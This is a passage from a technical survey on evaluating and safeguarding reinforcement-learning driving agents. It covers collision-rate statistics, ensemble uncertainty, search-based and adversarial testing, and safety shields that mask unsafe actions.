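The denominator can also change the result. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) counts collisions per episode, per 1,000 time steps and per kilometre. Suppose one car drives at 10 metres per second and another at 5 metres per second, and both crash once every 100 km. They have the same rate per kilometre, but the slower car has half the rate per time step. *DriveVLM-RL* also records the speed at impact, which separates a scrape from a serious crash.

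Fan divides the number of vehicles involved in a collision by the number of vehicles that departed. The collision count includes cars that follow a standard model of human driving, and a collision between two cars adds two to it. With 7,897 vehicles, a rate of 0.593% means that about 47 were in a collision during a run of less than 17 minutes. This rate cannot be compared with a rate per junction crossing, because a vehicle may pass several junctions.

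### What a test without collisions proves

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent episodes without a collision. Its true collision rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean test is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

An agent that collides in 0.1% of episodes on average has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without a collision. At a collision rate of 0.3%, the chance is 5%. It is even lower at higher rates, so 0.3% is the upper 95% confidence limit on the collision rate after a test with no collisions. For n episodes without a collision, the limit is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

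| Episodes without a collision | Upper 95% limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Driving studies often use test sizes near the top of this table. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluated its value-based agents on 25 cases, with five seeds at each of five traffic levels. The seeds varied the test traffic, not the training. If each case were a single episode, a result with no collisions would still be consistent with a true collision rate as high as 11%.

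Anvar and colleagues trained a DQN with a reward that gave equal weight to the simulator's reward and a language model's rating of each action. The agent completed all 100 motorway episodes without a collision after 20,000 training steps, and collided in one of 100 after 50,000 steps. The first result is compatible with any collision rate up to 3%, so the second doesn't show that the agent got worse.

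If there is one collision, the upper limit is about 4.7/n. For Hafidi and colleagues' braking agent, which failed once in 1,000 episodes, the limit is 0.47%. Their results section reports a success rate of 99.9%, which matches this count, but their abstract reports 99.99%, which would mean one failure in 10,000 episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

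The same reasoning applies to comparisons between agents. Tram and colleagues' collision rates of 1.75% and 0.85% would correspond to about five and three collisions in one evaluation of 300 episodes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The published rates seem to be averages over several evaluations, which makes them more precise, but each evaluation during training tests a different version of the network. The difference in success rates, 98% against 87.5%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

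These limits apply only to situations drawn the same way as the test episodes. A thousand episodes without a collision in which the agent follows a single car give no limit on the collision rate in traffic where cars cut in.

### Five seeds on the same test episodes

The rule of three assumes that the episodes are independent, but Xie and Liu's 20,000 test runs are not, because five networks each drove from the same 4,000 starting states. A starting state that is difficult for one network is probably difficult for the others. If the 4,000 states leave out a dangerous combination of speeds and distances, none of the runs tests it.

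A common formula estimates how many independent runs such a test is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of networks that share each starting state, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With n = 20,000 and m = 5:

- If the outcomes are unrelated (ρ = 0), the test is worth 20,000 runs.
- If ρ = 0.5, it is worth about 6,700.
- If all networks always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1), it is worth 4,000.

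A test without collisions would then give upper limits of 0.015%, 0.045% and 0.075% respectively. Running the same network five times from the same states would add no information, because Xie and Liu's simulated traffic contains no randomness and every run would be identical.

Hafidi and colleagues' test has a similar weakness. They ran each scenario twice, once with an alert driver and once with a drowsy one, which delayed the agent's actions by half a second. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the delay, because the two runs are otherwise the same, but it means that the 1,000 episodes may contain far fewer than 1,000 different situations. Reusing test episodes helps to compare two agents but adds less to what is known about either one's collision rate.

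Episodes can also be dependent because they share a network. Cao and Yun tested each of five trained DQNs in 20 batches of 100 episodes, for 10,000 episodes in total. At the roundabout, the average collision rate was 14.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points across batches. If all five networks had the same true rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points. The rest is most likely due to differences between the networks, with true rates spread by 6 or 7 points around the average.

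This makes the average much less certain than it would be with 10,000 independent episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.7 points. But an estimate of how well the training method does on average is based on a sample of only five networks, so its margin is about ±9 points, and the true average could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 23%. Narrowing this range would take more training runs, because more test episodes would barely help.

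Once a manufacturer has chosen a network, the relevant number is how many independent situations that one network has driven through.

### How far a car must drive to match people

Human drivers crash so rarely that showing an automated car matches them takes a lot of test driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers in the four American cities of a recent study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 396,000 km. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive three times as far, about 1.2 million km, without any such crash before its makers could claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

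Deaths are far rarer. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the American benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating a rate that low requires 275 million miles, or about 440 million km, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer if the difference is small. If the car's true death rate is 20% lower, it would be involved in about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. But a count of 43 could also come from a true average as high as about 55, so 5 billion miles is barely enough to tell the two rates apart.

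In *Driving to safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that demonstrating an automated car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before such cars go on sale.

A post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. Nobody would develop such a car without many precautions, so its developers have some confidence in it before the first test. The post suggests asking instead how much the test driving adds to that confidence.

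Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car crashes only once in 10 million km, and think that it otherwise crashes once in 100,000 km. After 300,000 km without a crash, they can be 99.4% sure that it has the lower crash rate. If they had started at 50%, the same drive would bring them to 95%. Engineers can use this approach to learn from a feasible amount of driving, but the result depends on their starting confidence, which needs its own evidence.

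Simulated episodes are easy to run but hard to convert into road distance. If a road had one junction per kilometre and each resembled an episode in Tram and colleagues' test, their DQN would crash about every 57 km. Human drivers go nearly 7,000 times as far between police-reported crashes. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because every simulated episode contains a conflict with crossing traffic, while many real junctions are empty. To match the human rate on that road, the agent would still need to crash less than once in 396,000 crossings, and demonstrating this would take about 1.2 million crossings without a crash. A fast simulator could run that many, but the result would hold only for the simulator's traffic.

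### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published *Rise of the machines*, a study of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

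The main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, whereas the data on human drivers contain only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that, of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, from all companies, only 22% were likely to be reportable. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, including 64 without a human supervisor over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles.

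Waymo's rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, or one every 1.3 million km. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction compared with human drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Judgements about borderline cases add some uncertainty, but human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the advantage would disappear only if the researchers had missed about 139 reportable Waymo crashes. People also fail to report some crashes that they should, which would make the human rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

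Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The study cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would be involved in only about 0.5 deaths over 50 million miles. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

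Waymo has not named its learning algorithm, so none of this is evidence for or against value-based agents. The crash rate also depends on the whole system, including its sensors, safety checks and the choice of where it operates. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied.

The 68% would not measure a Q-network's contribution even if Waymo announced that one chooses its cars' manoeuvres. Measuring that contribution would require driving the same car on the same roads with two different decision methods, and no published study has done this with a value-based agent over distances close to those above.

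## Testing situations the training did not cover

A DQN outputs a Q-value for every action in every state, including states unlike any it met in training, and the Q-values don't indicate whether a state is unfamiliar. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a Double DQN to drive a 16-metre articulated lorry on a simulated three-lane, one-way motorway with 25 cars, whose preferred speeds were between 15 and 35 metres per second. The agent collided only occasionally in new episodes with the same kind of traffic.

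They then put a stationary car in the lorry's lane, with slower traffic in the middle lane that left no room to change lanes. The agent braked too late and hit the car. In another test, the lorry was behind a slow vehicle while a car approached from behind in the left-hand lane at 55 metres per second. The agent pulled out to overtake, and the car could not brake in time. These were individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate.

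### Why the lorry braked too late

A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a stops after a distance of

v² / (2a)

The lorry was doing 25 metres per second, and the agent could brake at either 1 or 4 metres per second squared. Hard braking stops the lorry in about 78 metres, and gentle braking in about 312. The agent could detect other vehicles up to 200 metres away. If it had braked gently from the moment it detected the stationary car, the lorry would have hit the car at 15 metres per second.

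Braking hard from that moment would have stopped the lorry with room to spare. The agent makes one decision a second, so at full speed the lorry covers 25 metres between decisions. If the lorry keeps its speed at first, it can still stop by braking hard at 200, 175, 150, 125 or 100 metres. Braking hard at 75 metres is too late to avoid a collision, but reduces the impact speed to only about 5 metres per second.

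In training, the slowest cars had a target speed of 15 metres per second, so the lorry usually closed in on them at 10 metres per second or less. Gentle braking can bring that closing speed to zero within 50 metres. The stationary car raised the closing speed to 25 metres per second, which made the braking distance 6.25 times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An agent that had learned to brake gently at the distances that worked in training would start braking far too late.

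The overtaking failure has a similar explanation. The agent could not abort a lane change, which took four seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 35 metres per second gains 40 metres on the lorry, while one travelling at 55 metres per second gains 120 metres.

A simple range check on the inputs would have flagged both situations. The network's input for another vehicle's relative speed was scaled to lie between −1 and 1, but the stationary car produced a value of −1.25 and the speeding car 1.5. However, a range check cannot recognise new combinations of familiar values, which probably account for most unfamiliar traffic situations.

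### Ten networks and their disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty comes from an agent's lack of experience with a situation. To estimate it, Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks instead of one and measured how much their Q-values differed. They adapted a method that Osband and colleagues had developed to help agents explore. Each member k of the ensemble computes its Q-values as the sum of two networks:

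Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Training changes the weights of f_k, while p_k, called the prior, keeps its random starting weights. The factor β, which was 50 in the motorway study, sets how much the prior contributes.

1. Create ten pairs of networks with random weights.
2. At the start of each training episode, pick one pair at random and let it drive by its own greedy policy. This replaces the random actions of an ordinary DQN.
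3. Add every experience to each pair's replay buffer with a probability of one half, so that the ten pairs learn from different samples.
4. Train each f_k with the usual Double DQN loss, applied to the sum of both networks.
5. After training, rank the actions by the average of the ten Q-values.

Suppose, for example, that there are three pairs and that the true value of an action in a familiar state is 60. If the priors contribute 20, −10 and 5, training pushes the other three networks towards 40, 70 and 55 to bring each sum to 60. In an unfamiliar state, where training has never corrected the sums, the priors might contribute 35, −25 and 10 and the trained networks 45, 60 and 50, giving sums of 80, 35 and 60. Without priors, networks that learned from largely the same data could extrapolate in the same way and agree by accident.

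Disagreement is measured by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the Q-values divided by their mean. In the unfamiliar state above, it is 18.4 / 58.3, or about 0.32. During test episodes with ordinary traffic, the coefficient for the chosen action settled at around 0.01 after about four million training steps. Hoel and colleagues therefore set the limit at 0.02. No true Q-value could exceed 100 in this task, and at a mean of 100 the limit allows a standard deviation of 2 points.

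The agent takes the action with the highest average Q-value among those below the limit. If no action qualifies, it uses a fallback action, here staying in lane and braking at 4 metres per second squared.

With this rule, the lorry stopped in time. The uncertainty rose above the limit as soon as the stationary car came within 200 metres, which triggered hard braking. The ensemble's Q-values were no better than the DQN's at this point. Keeping the current speed still had the highest Q-value while the car was far away, and the lorry would have crashed if it had chosen its actions by Q-value alone.

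In the overtaking test, the highest Q-values were again for changing lanes, but their coefficient of variation was above 0.025. The coefficient for staying in lane and braking gently was about 0.015, so the agent did that until the speeding car had passed, and then overtook. In several tests with oncoming vehicles, which never appeared in training, the coefficient was above 0.2.

### Ensembles at a crowded junction

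The motorway tests show that an ensemble can recognise a few hand-picked situations. In their 2021 junction study, Hoel and colleagues also measured collision rates. They combined the ensemble with their quantile network (IQN) to form an ensemble quantile network (EQN). The EQN estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the spread across quantiles, averaged over the ten members, and epistemic uncertainty from the spread of the ten members' average returns.

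In this study they compared the standard deviations themselves with fixed limits and dropped the division by the mean. That is sensible for a task with rewards of +10 and −10, because the mean can be close to zero and the ratio would then be huge even if the networks nearly agreed. When either limit is exceeded, the lorry stops before the junction if it still can. These are the results in the same dense traffic as in the CVaR comparison above:

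| Agent | Collisions (% of episodes) | Mean crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0 | 31.7 |
| Ensemble of ten, no limit | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 and epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Even without limits, the EQN collided less than a quarter as often as the DQN and took about the same time. Averaging ten networks probably helps because some of their errors cancel out. The plain ensemble was also safer than the DQN, but it took six seconds longer, so part of its safety gain may come from more cautious driving.

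The aleatoric limit of 1.5 accounts for most of the delay in the last row. Adding the epistemic limit removed the remaining collisions, about 15 in 5,000 runs, and added only 1.7 seconds per crossing. The epistemic limit helped even though all of these episodes came from the training distribution. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differ after training.

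The five trained agents drove the same 1,000 episodes, so their 5,000 runs are not fully independent. For the zero in the last row, the rule of three therefore gives an upper 95% limit between 0.06% (counting 5,000 runs) and 0.3% (counting 1,000).

### Faster cars than in training

Hoel and colleagues tested outside the training distribution by raising the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 to 25 metres per second. The lorry started close to the junction at 7 metres per second with a clear view, so hidden cars could not affect the result. A crossing car 60 metres away arrives in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second, but in 2.6 seconds at 23.

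Without an uncertainty limit, the ensemble collided much more often as the cars got faster. In one case, the lorry pulled out in front of a car doing 23 metres per second. With a strict limit, the lorry waited and collisions stayed close to zero at all speeds, but a growing number of runs timed out because it had not crossed after 100 seconds. Waiting is the right response to unfamiliar traffic, but someone needs to take over if the lorry never crosses.

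Within the training distribution, β and the number of networks made fairly little difference. With the priors switched off, the ensemble still crossed with a 3.0% collision rate, and 30 networks did no better than ten. In the faster traffic, however, ensembles with a small β or few networks often failed to detect that the situation was unusual. Tuning these settings only on familiar episodes could therefore produce an ensemble that drives well but gives no useful warnings. Too large a β is also a problem, because the trained networks then have difficulty compensating for the priors.

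### When all ten networks are wrong

The limit is hard to choose. In the overtaking test, the dangerous lane change had a coefficient of just over 0.025, and gentle braking, the safe alternative, had about 0.015. A limit of 0.03 might have let the lorry pull out, while a limit of 0.01 would have rejected both actions and triggered hard braking in front of any following vehicle. Hoel and colleagues derived 0.02 from familiar traffic alone, which shows how much disagreement is normal but not how much is dangerous. The limits in the junction study also depend on the size of the rewards. Doubling all rewards doubles the standard deviations, so the same limit becomes twice as strict.

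A more basic problem is that the networks can agree and still be wrong. If every simulated driver brakes when the agent pulls out, all ten networks learn that pulling out is safe. On a real road, a driver looking at a phone may not brake, but the positions and speeds the networks receive can be exactly the same as in training. The networks will then still agree that pulling out is safe.

A correct warning can also come too late. The lorry at the junction could brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, so at 15 metres per second it needed 37.5 metres to stop. When less distance than that remains, the backup rule follows the agent's own choice, since stopping in the middle of the junction could also cause a crash.

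Training time is a smaller obstacle. On a desktop computer, the motorway ensemble took 72 hours to train and the DQN took 36. In the junction study, training took 12 hours for the DQN, 72 for the ensemble and 96 for the EQN. Osband and colleagues report that a better parallel implementation can reduce the extra time to about 20%.

Hoel and colleagues see the uncertainty estimates mainly as a supplement, and they expect a real vehicle to need a separate safety layer anyway. They suggest that the estimates may be even more useful for finding situations to add to the training, but they did not test this.

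### Training against one kind of driver and testing against another

Changing how other cars drive is a good test of confident errors, because the agent's inputs do not show which rules those cars follow. For instance, Yan and colleagues' merging agent collided far more often once some drivers forced their way into other lanes. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with eight models of human drivers.

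Three of Jiang and colleagues' models follow hand-written rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, with some parameters fitted to recordings of German motorway traffic. Three are neural networks trained on the same recordings. The last two accelerate and steer at random. For each model, Jiang and colleagues trained DQNs in a fast version of Highway-env with three lanes and 20 vehicles, using three seeds and 40,000 steps. They then tested every agent against all eight models for 100 episodes each. The test versions of the fitted models were based on recordings that the training versions had not used.

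Agents trained among rule-based drivers generally earned less reward when tested among neural-network drivers, while agents trained among neural-network drivers kept most of their performance among rule-based ones. Surprisingly, training with the same driver model as in the test was not always best. Agents trained with the intelligent driver model, a standard rule for keeping distance, earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested with it, less than agents trained with five of the other seven models earned in the same test.

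The likely reason is that the rule-based drivers create too few dangerous situations. Driving among themselves, they crashed in at most 0.06% of cases, while the neural-network drivers crashed in 45 to 63% and often left the road. An agent trained among the neural-network drivers therefore gets far more practice with danger. That practice isn't enough by itself, because agents trained among the random drivers, which crashed in more than 90% of cases, did poorly.

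A realistic-looking simulator does not guarantee good training. Jiang and colleagues scored methods of choosing a driver model from 0 (the method picked the best model for training) to 1 (it picked the worst). Choosing the model whose speeds, accelerations and distances best matched the recordings scored 0 on the motorway, but the equivalent method scored 1 in a task where a robot takes an object from a person.

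Jiang and colleagues report these results as rewards and do not report how often their agents collided. A lower reward can mean more crashes, slower driving or less time in the right-hand lane. Some crashes in the tests with neural-network drivers may also have been unavoidable. The collision rate with each driver model would be a more informative measure for a safety test, and at least one model should be of a type that was absent from the agent's training.

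### Searching for failures with a genetic algorithm

The tests described so far require someone to think of each situation, such as a stationary car or a faster one. Random testing does not, but it is slow. If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, finding a failure takes 10,000 episodes on average. Search methods are meant to find failures sooner by using the results of earlier tests. The share of a search's tests that end in failure does not directly measure the collision rate on the road, because the search is designed to favour dangerous situations.

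Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a genetic algorithm for testing DQNs, which they call STARLA. It treats whole episodes like organisms that can mutate and exchange parts:

1. Run the agent from random starting points to obtain a first population, 1,500 episodes in their experiments.
2. Group similar states. Two states belong to the same group if the Q-values of every action fall into the same interval.
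3. Train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from the groups that occur in an episode whether it contains a failure.
4. Score each episode by its reward, its predicted probability of failure, and how clearly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the next best ones. Low rewards, high failure probabilities and narrow preferences count as promising.
5. Cut a promising episode at a random point, find another episode that passes through the same group of states, and swap the remaining parts.
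6. Slightly change one state in an episode and run the agent from there.
7. Keep the best episodes on each score and repeat for up to ten generations.
8. Run the final candidates and discard those that the agent does not reproduce.

STARLA found more failures than random testing on two toy problems, using the same number of test episodes. In the first, the agent balances a pole on a cart and fails if the cart leaves its track. STARLA found 2,367 of these failures, and random testing found 1,789. In the second, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and the agent fails if the car goes over the wrong edge. STARLA found 466 of these failures, and random testing found 390.

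These agents failed often. Random testing found its 1,789 failures in 5,441 episodes (33%), and the car failed in about 13% of random episodes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, because the random forest would have very few examples to learn from.

STARLA's grouping of states is a particular weakness for value-based agents, because the search relies on the Q-values it is supposed to test. If a network wrongly gives a dangerous state the same Q-values as a safe one, STARLA puts both in the same group. In traffic, swapping parts of two episodes at states in the same group could also join scenes in which the other cars are in different places, creating an episode that could never happen.

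Step 8 removes many, but not all, impossible episodes. When the agent deviates from a candidate episode, STARLA shows the agent the recorded state instead of the actual one and checks whether it then takes the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two states are similar and real sensors are noisy. Some of the failures may still require a sensor error at a specific moment.

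### Starting with the hardest situations

Reward is not a reliable way to find the failures of a well-trained agent. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out that every successful run of their pole-balancing agent earned the same reward, so the reward could not show which of those runs had nearly failed. Their method, prior random testing, does not use the reward. The tester specifies in advance which settings they expect to make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed, and the method tries those first while spreading the remaining tests evenly.

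The method chooses the starting conditions of a new test one setting at a time. It finds the largest gap in the values tried so far for each setting, and begins with the setting whose gap is largest relative to its range. Suppose a tester varies the speed of a crossing car from 0 to 30 metres per second and has already tried 0, 3, 9 and 21. The speed farthest from any tested value is 30, which is 9 away from 21, so the next test uses a speed close to 30. The test after that uses a speed close to 15, which is 6 away from both 9 and 21. After choosing a value for one setting, the method keeps only the earlier tests with a similar value, finds the largest gap among them in the next setting, and continues until it has chosen every setting.

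This procedure favours the ends of each range. If the hardest values lie in the middle, the tester applies a formula that swaps the middle and the ends.

Lin and colleagues tested agents that had failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests each method needed to find the first failure. MDPFuzz, an older method, changes earlier test cases and uses the reward as a guide.

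| Task | Random testing | Prior random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Driving out of a valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Walking robot | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

In the pole task, the reward-guided search was nearly five times slower than random testing. It did much better in the valley task, where low rewards surrounded the failures, but its count of 96 tests excludes the 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. Prior random testing was slower there because the testers had expected failures in the middle, and the failures lay to one side.

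When Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of agents trained with different algorithms, they found large clusters near the hardest settings and also isolated failures elsewhere. The clusters were similar across algorithms, so a tester's guess about where one agent fails may also hold for another. Finding the isolated failures required testing evenly across the range of settings, which was slow.

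None of these tasks involved traffic, and most of the agents were not value-based. Guessing the hardest settings is also more difficult on the road. Lin and colleagues suggest more vehicles as the hard case for CARLA, but in one setting of the 14-junction network described earlier, reducing the number of cars slightly increased the share that collided. Covering the possible settings is difficult too, because trying only two values for each of the twenty numbers in Xie and Liu's junction gives about a million combinations. The method also controls only the start of an episode, so a failure that depends on another driver braking five seconds later may never appear.

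### Traffic trained to cause crashes

To find failures that depend on what other drivers do during an episode, researchers can train those drivers to cause crashes. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with a duelling DQN. They start with a motorway simulation in which each background car picks its actions with the frequencies observed in real traffic. The probability of a whole scenario is

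P(s₀) · Π P(s_{k+1} | s_k, u_k) · π(u_k | s_k)

where s₀ is the starting situation, u_k is the background cars' action at step k, and π is their driving policy. The tester cannot change the car under test or the physics, but can replace π. The DQN that takes its place receives a reward only when a crash happens, so it learns to choose the actions that make one most likely.

Background cars in a test can cause crashes that are not evidence of how well the tested car drives. For example, if a background car swerves into it from one metre away, no policy could avoid the impact. A tester therefore has to check whether a reasonable driver could have prevented each crash.

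It is also hard to convert these crashes into a collision rate. Suppose real drivers brake hard for no reason in one episode out of 100,000, the trained traffic does so in half of its episodes, and the tested car crashes each time. Each crash should then count as 1/50,000 of a crash, which brings the rate back to one in 100,000. This correction works only if the trained traffic takes each action that could lead to a crash at least some of the time. The learned policy in Sun and colleagues' method always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so testing with it would never produce crashes that follow from other actions, and weighting cannot add them back.

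Training the tester is worthwhile only if it finds more failures than random actions would. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on earlier evidence that MORLOT, a testing method based on Q-learning, does so. They repeated the original experiment, in which the car under test used TransFuser, a neural network that plans a trajectory from camera and lidar data. MORLOT controlled the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather in the CARLA simulator to make the car violate six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting anyone.

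The original comparison measured collisions differently for the two methods. It used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT, but for random testing it only checked whether the measured distance between two objects had fallen to zero. In many collisions the distance stayed slightly above zero, so the check missed them. When the sensors were used for both methods, the difference disappeared. On the straight route, MORLOT found an average of 6.15 violations in four hours and random testing found 6.20, compared with only 1.70 for random testing under the original measurement.

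Giamattei and colleagues traced MORLOT's poor learning to its table of Q-values. Each state in the table consisted of the exact values of 19 mostly continuous variables, so the same state almost never recurred and MORLOT could not reuse what it had learned. MORLOT also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. It received a high reward because the car passed close to them, but the car never hit one.

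They then trained a DQN tester whose only goal was to cause a collision with the vehicle in front. It found about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Its reward grew as the two vehicles got closer, so on the left turn it learned to steer the vehicle in front back towards the tested car without causing a crash. Like a driving agent, a tester trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a badly shaped reward.

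In most of the collisions, the vehicle in front hit a roadside obstacle and stopped with its rear still in the lane, and the tested car failed to avoid it. Counting these variations of one event separately makes a search look more productive than it is. Sun and colleagues therefore reduce each crash to a few main features, group similar crashes with a clustering algorithm, and examine typical examples from each group along with any crashes that fit no group.

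## Checking each action before the car carries it out

A safety layer checks each action the agent chooses against a rule before the car carries it out, and replaces any action that fails. The rule usually concerns physical quantities such as gaps and speeds, so the layer can stop a dangerous action even when all the networks in an ensemble agree that the action is good. The uncertainty-triggered fallback described above does nothing in that case.

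Value-based agents are easy to combine with such a layer because they rate every action, not only the best one. The layer works as follows:

1. List the actions in order of their Q-values.
2. Test the highest-ranked action against the rule.
3. If it fails, test the next one, and so on down the list.
4. Carry out the first action that passes. If none does, use a fallback action.

Suppose the Q-values are 8.5 for going, 8.3 for holding speed and 6 for stopping, and the safety rule excludes going. The car then holds its speed, since that is the remaining action with the highest Q-value. The network doesn't need retraining, because its Q-values already rank the remaining actions. An actor network outputs only a single acceleration, so if that is rejected, the safety layer has to compute a replacement. Researchers call removing actions from the list action masking, and they often call the safety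 layer a shield.

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) contrasts such online checks with offline verification. Engineers verifying a policy offline would have to cover every traffic situation that could occur, and start again after every update, whereas an online check only has to cover the car's current situation.

### How large a gap is safe

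The most common rule concerns the distance to the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the one in front suddenly brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 25² / (2 × 8) = 39.1 metres.

The car behind needs 1 second to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared during that second, so it covers 25.5 metres and reaches 26 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs another 26² / (2 × 4) = 84.5 metres. It travels 110 metres in total, 70.9 more than the car in front, so the gap has to be at least 71 metres. In general,

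d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_L² / (2b_L)

where v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its acceleration during that time and b its braking. v_L and b_L are the speed and braking of the car in front.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the car behind can also brake at 8 metres per second squared, 29 metres is enough. If both cars brake at 4, the distance is 32 metres. Optimistic limits let the car fit into traffic more easily but give it less protection when a driver brakes harder than expected.

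Comparing the two stopping points is not enough when the car behind brakes harder than the one in front. Suppose the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the car behind holds its speed for 1 second and then brakes at 8. The car behind would travel 14 metres less before stopping, but the gap would first shrink by 4 metres. If it started 3 metres behind, it would hit the car in front while both were still moving, so a complete rule needs a separate formula for this case.

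Some layers use a fixed distance instead. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces a distance of 20 metres in Highway-env. With the braking limits of the first example, that is enough only at speeds up to about 10 metres per second.

### A veto added after training

The simplest safety layer is used only after training, when the agent drives. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one to a DQN that merges onto a motorway. If the chosen action would violate a safety margin around the other vehicles, the layer replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted proximity risk. The layer doesn't change the network, so comparing results with and without it isolates its effect.

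Such a veto guarantees that the car never carries out an action that fails the test if another action passes it. The veto prevents collisions only if the test is based on correct predictions of what other drivers will do.

The veto can also make a good policy worse. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three routes that end in returns of 3, 2 and 1. The route with a return of 3 passes through an unsafe state and shares its first step with the route with a return of 1. An agent trained without the rule takes that first step because it expects a return of 3. The veto then blocks the unsafe state, leaving the agent with a return of 1. An agent trained with the rule would take the route with a return of 2. On a motorway, a car could similarly move into the left lane because its Q-values include the return from squeezing into a short gap further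 ahead, and get stuck there when the veto blocks that manoeuvre.

### The constraint inside the Q-update

Kalweit and colleagues solve this by applying the rule in training as well. The target becomes

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken only over the actions that pass in s′

In the junction example at the beginning, the target of 7.82 was calculated from the value of going in the next state, which was 8. If the rule forbids going there, the best remaining action is to hold speed, which is worth 7, and the target falls to −0.1 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.83. Forbidding the action also lowers the values of all the decisions that lead to that state.

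If the mask applies only when the agent chooses an action during training, the target could still take its maximum from a forbidden action. The agent never tries that action, so no experience would correct an estimate that is too high.

Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on lane changes in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The agent could stay in its lane, move left or move right. It had to change lanes safely, keep right when there was a gap of at least 10 seconds, and change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds. All methods learned from the same 500,000 randomly collected experiences. Over ten training runs, the constrained DQN was the only agent that met every limit at every step, and it also drove fast. The DQN with a veto added afterwards did not change lanes in any run.

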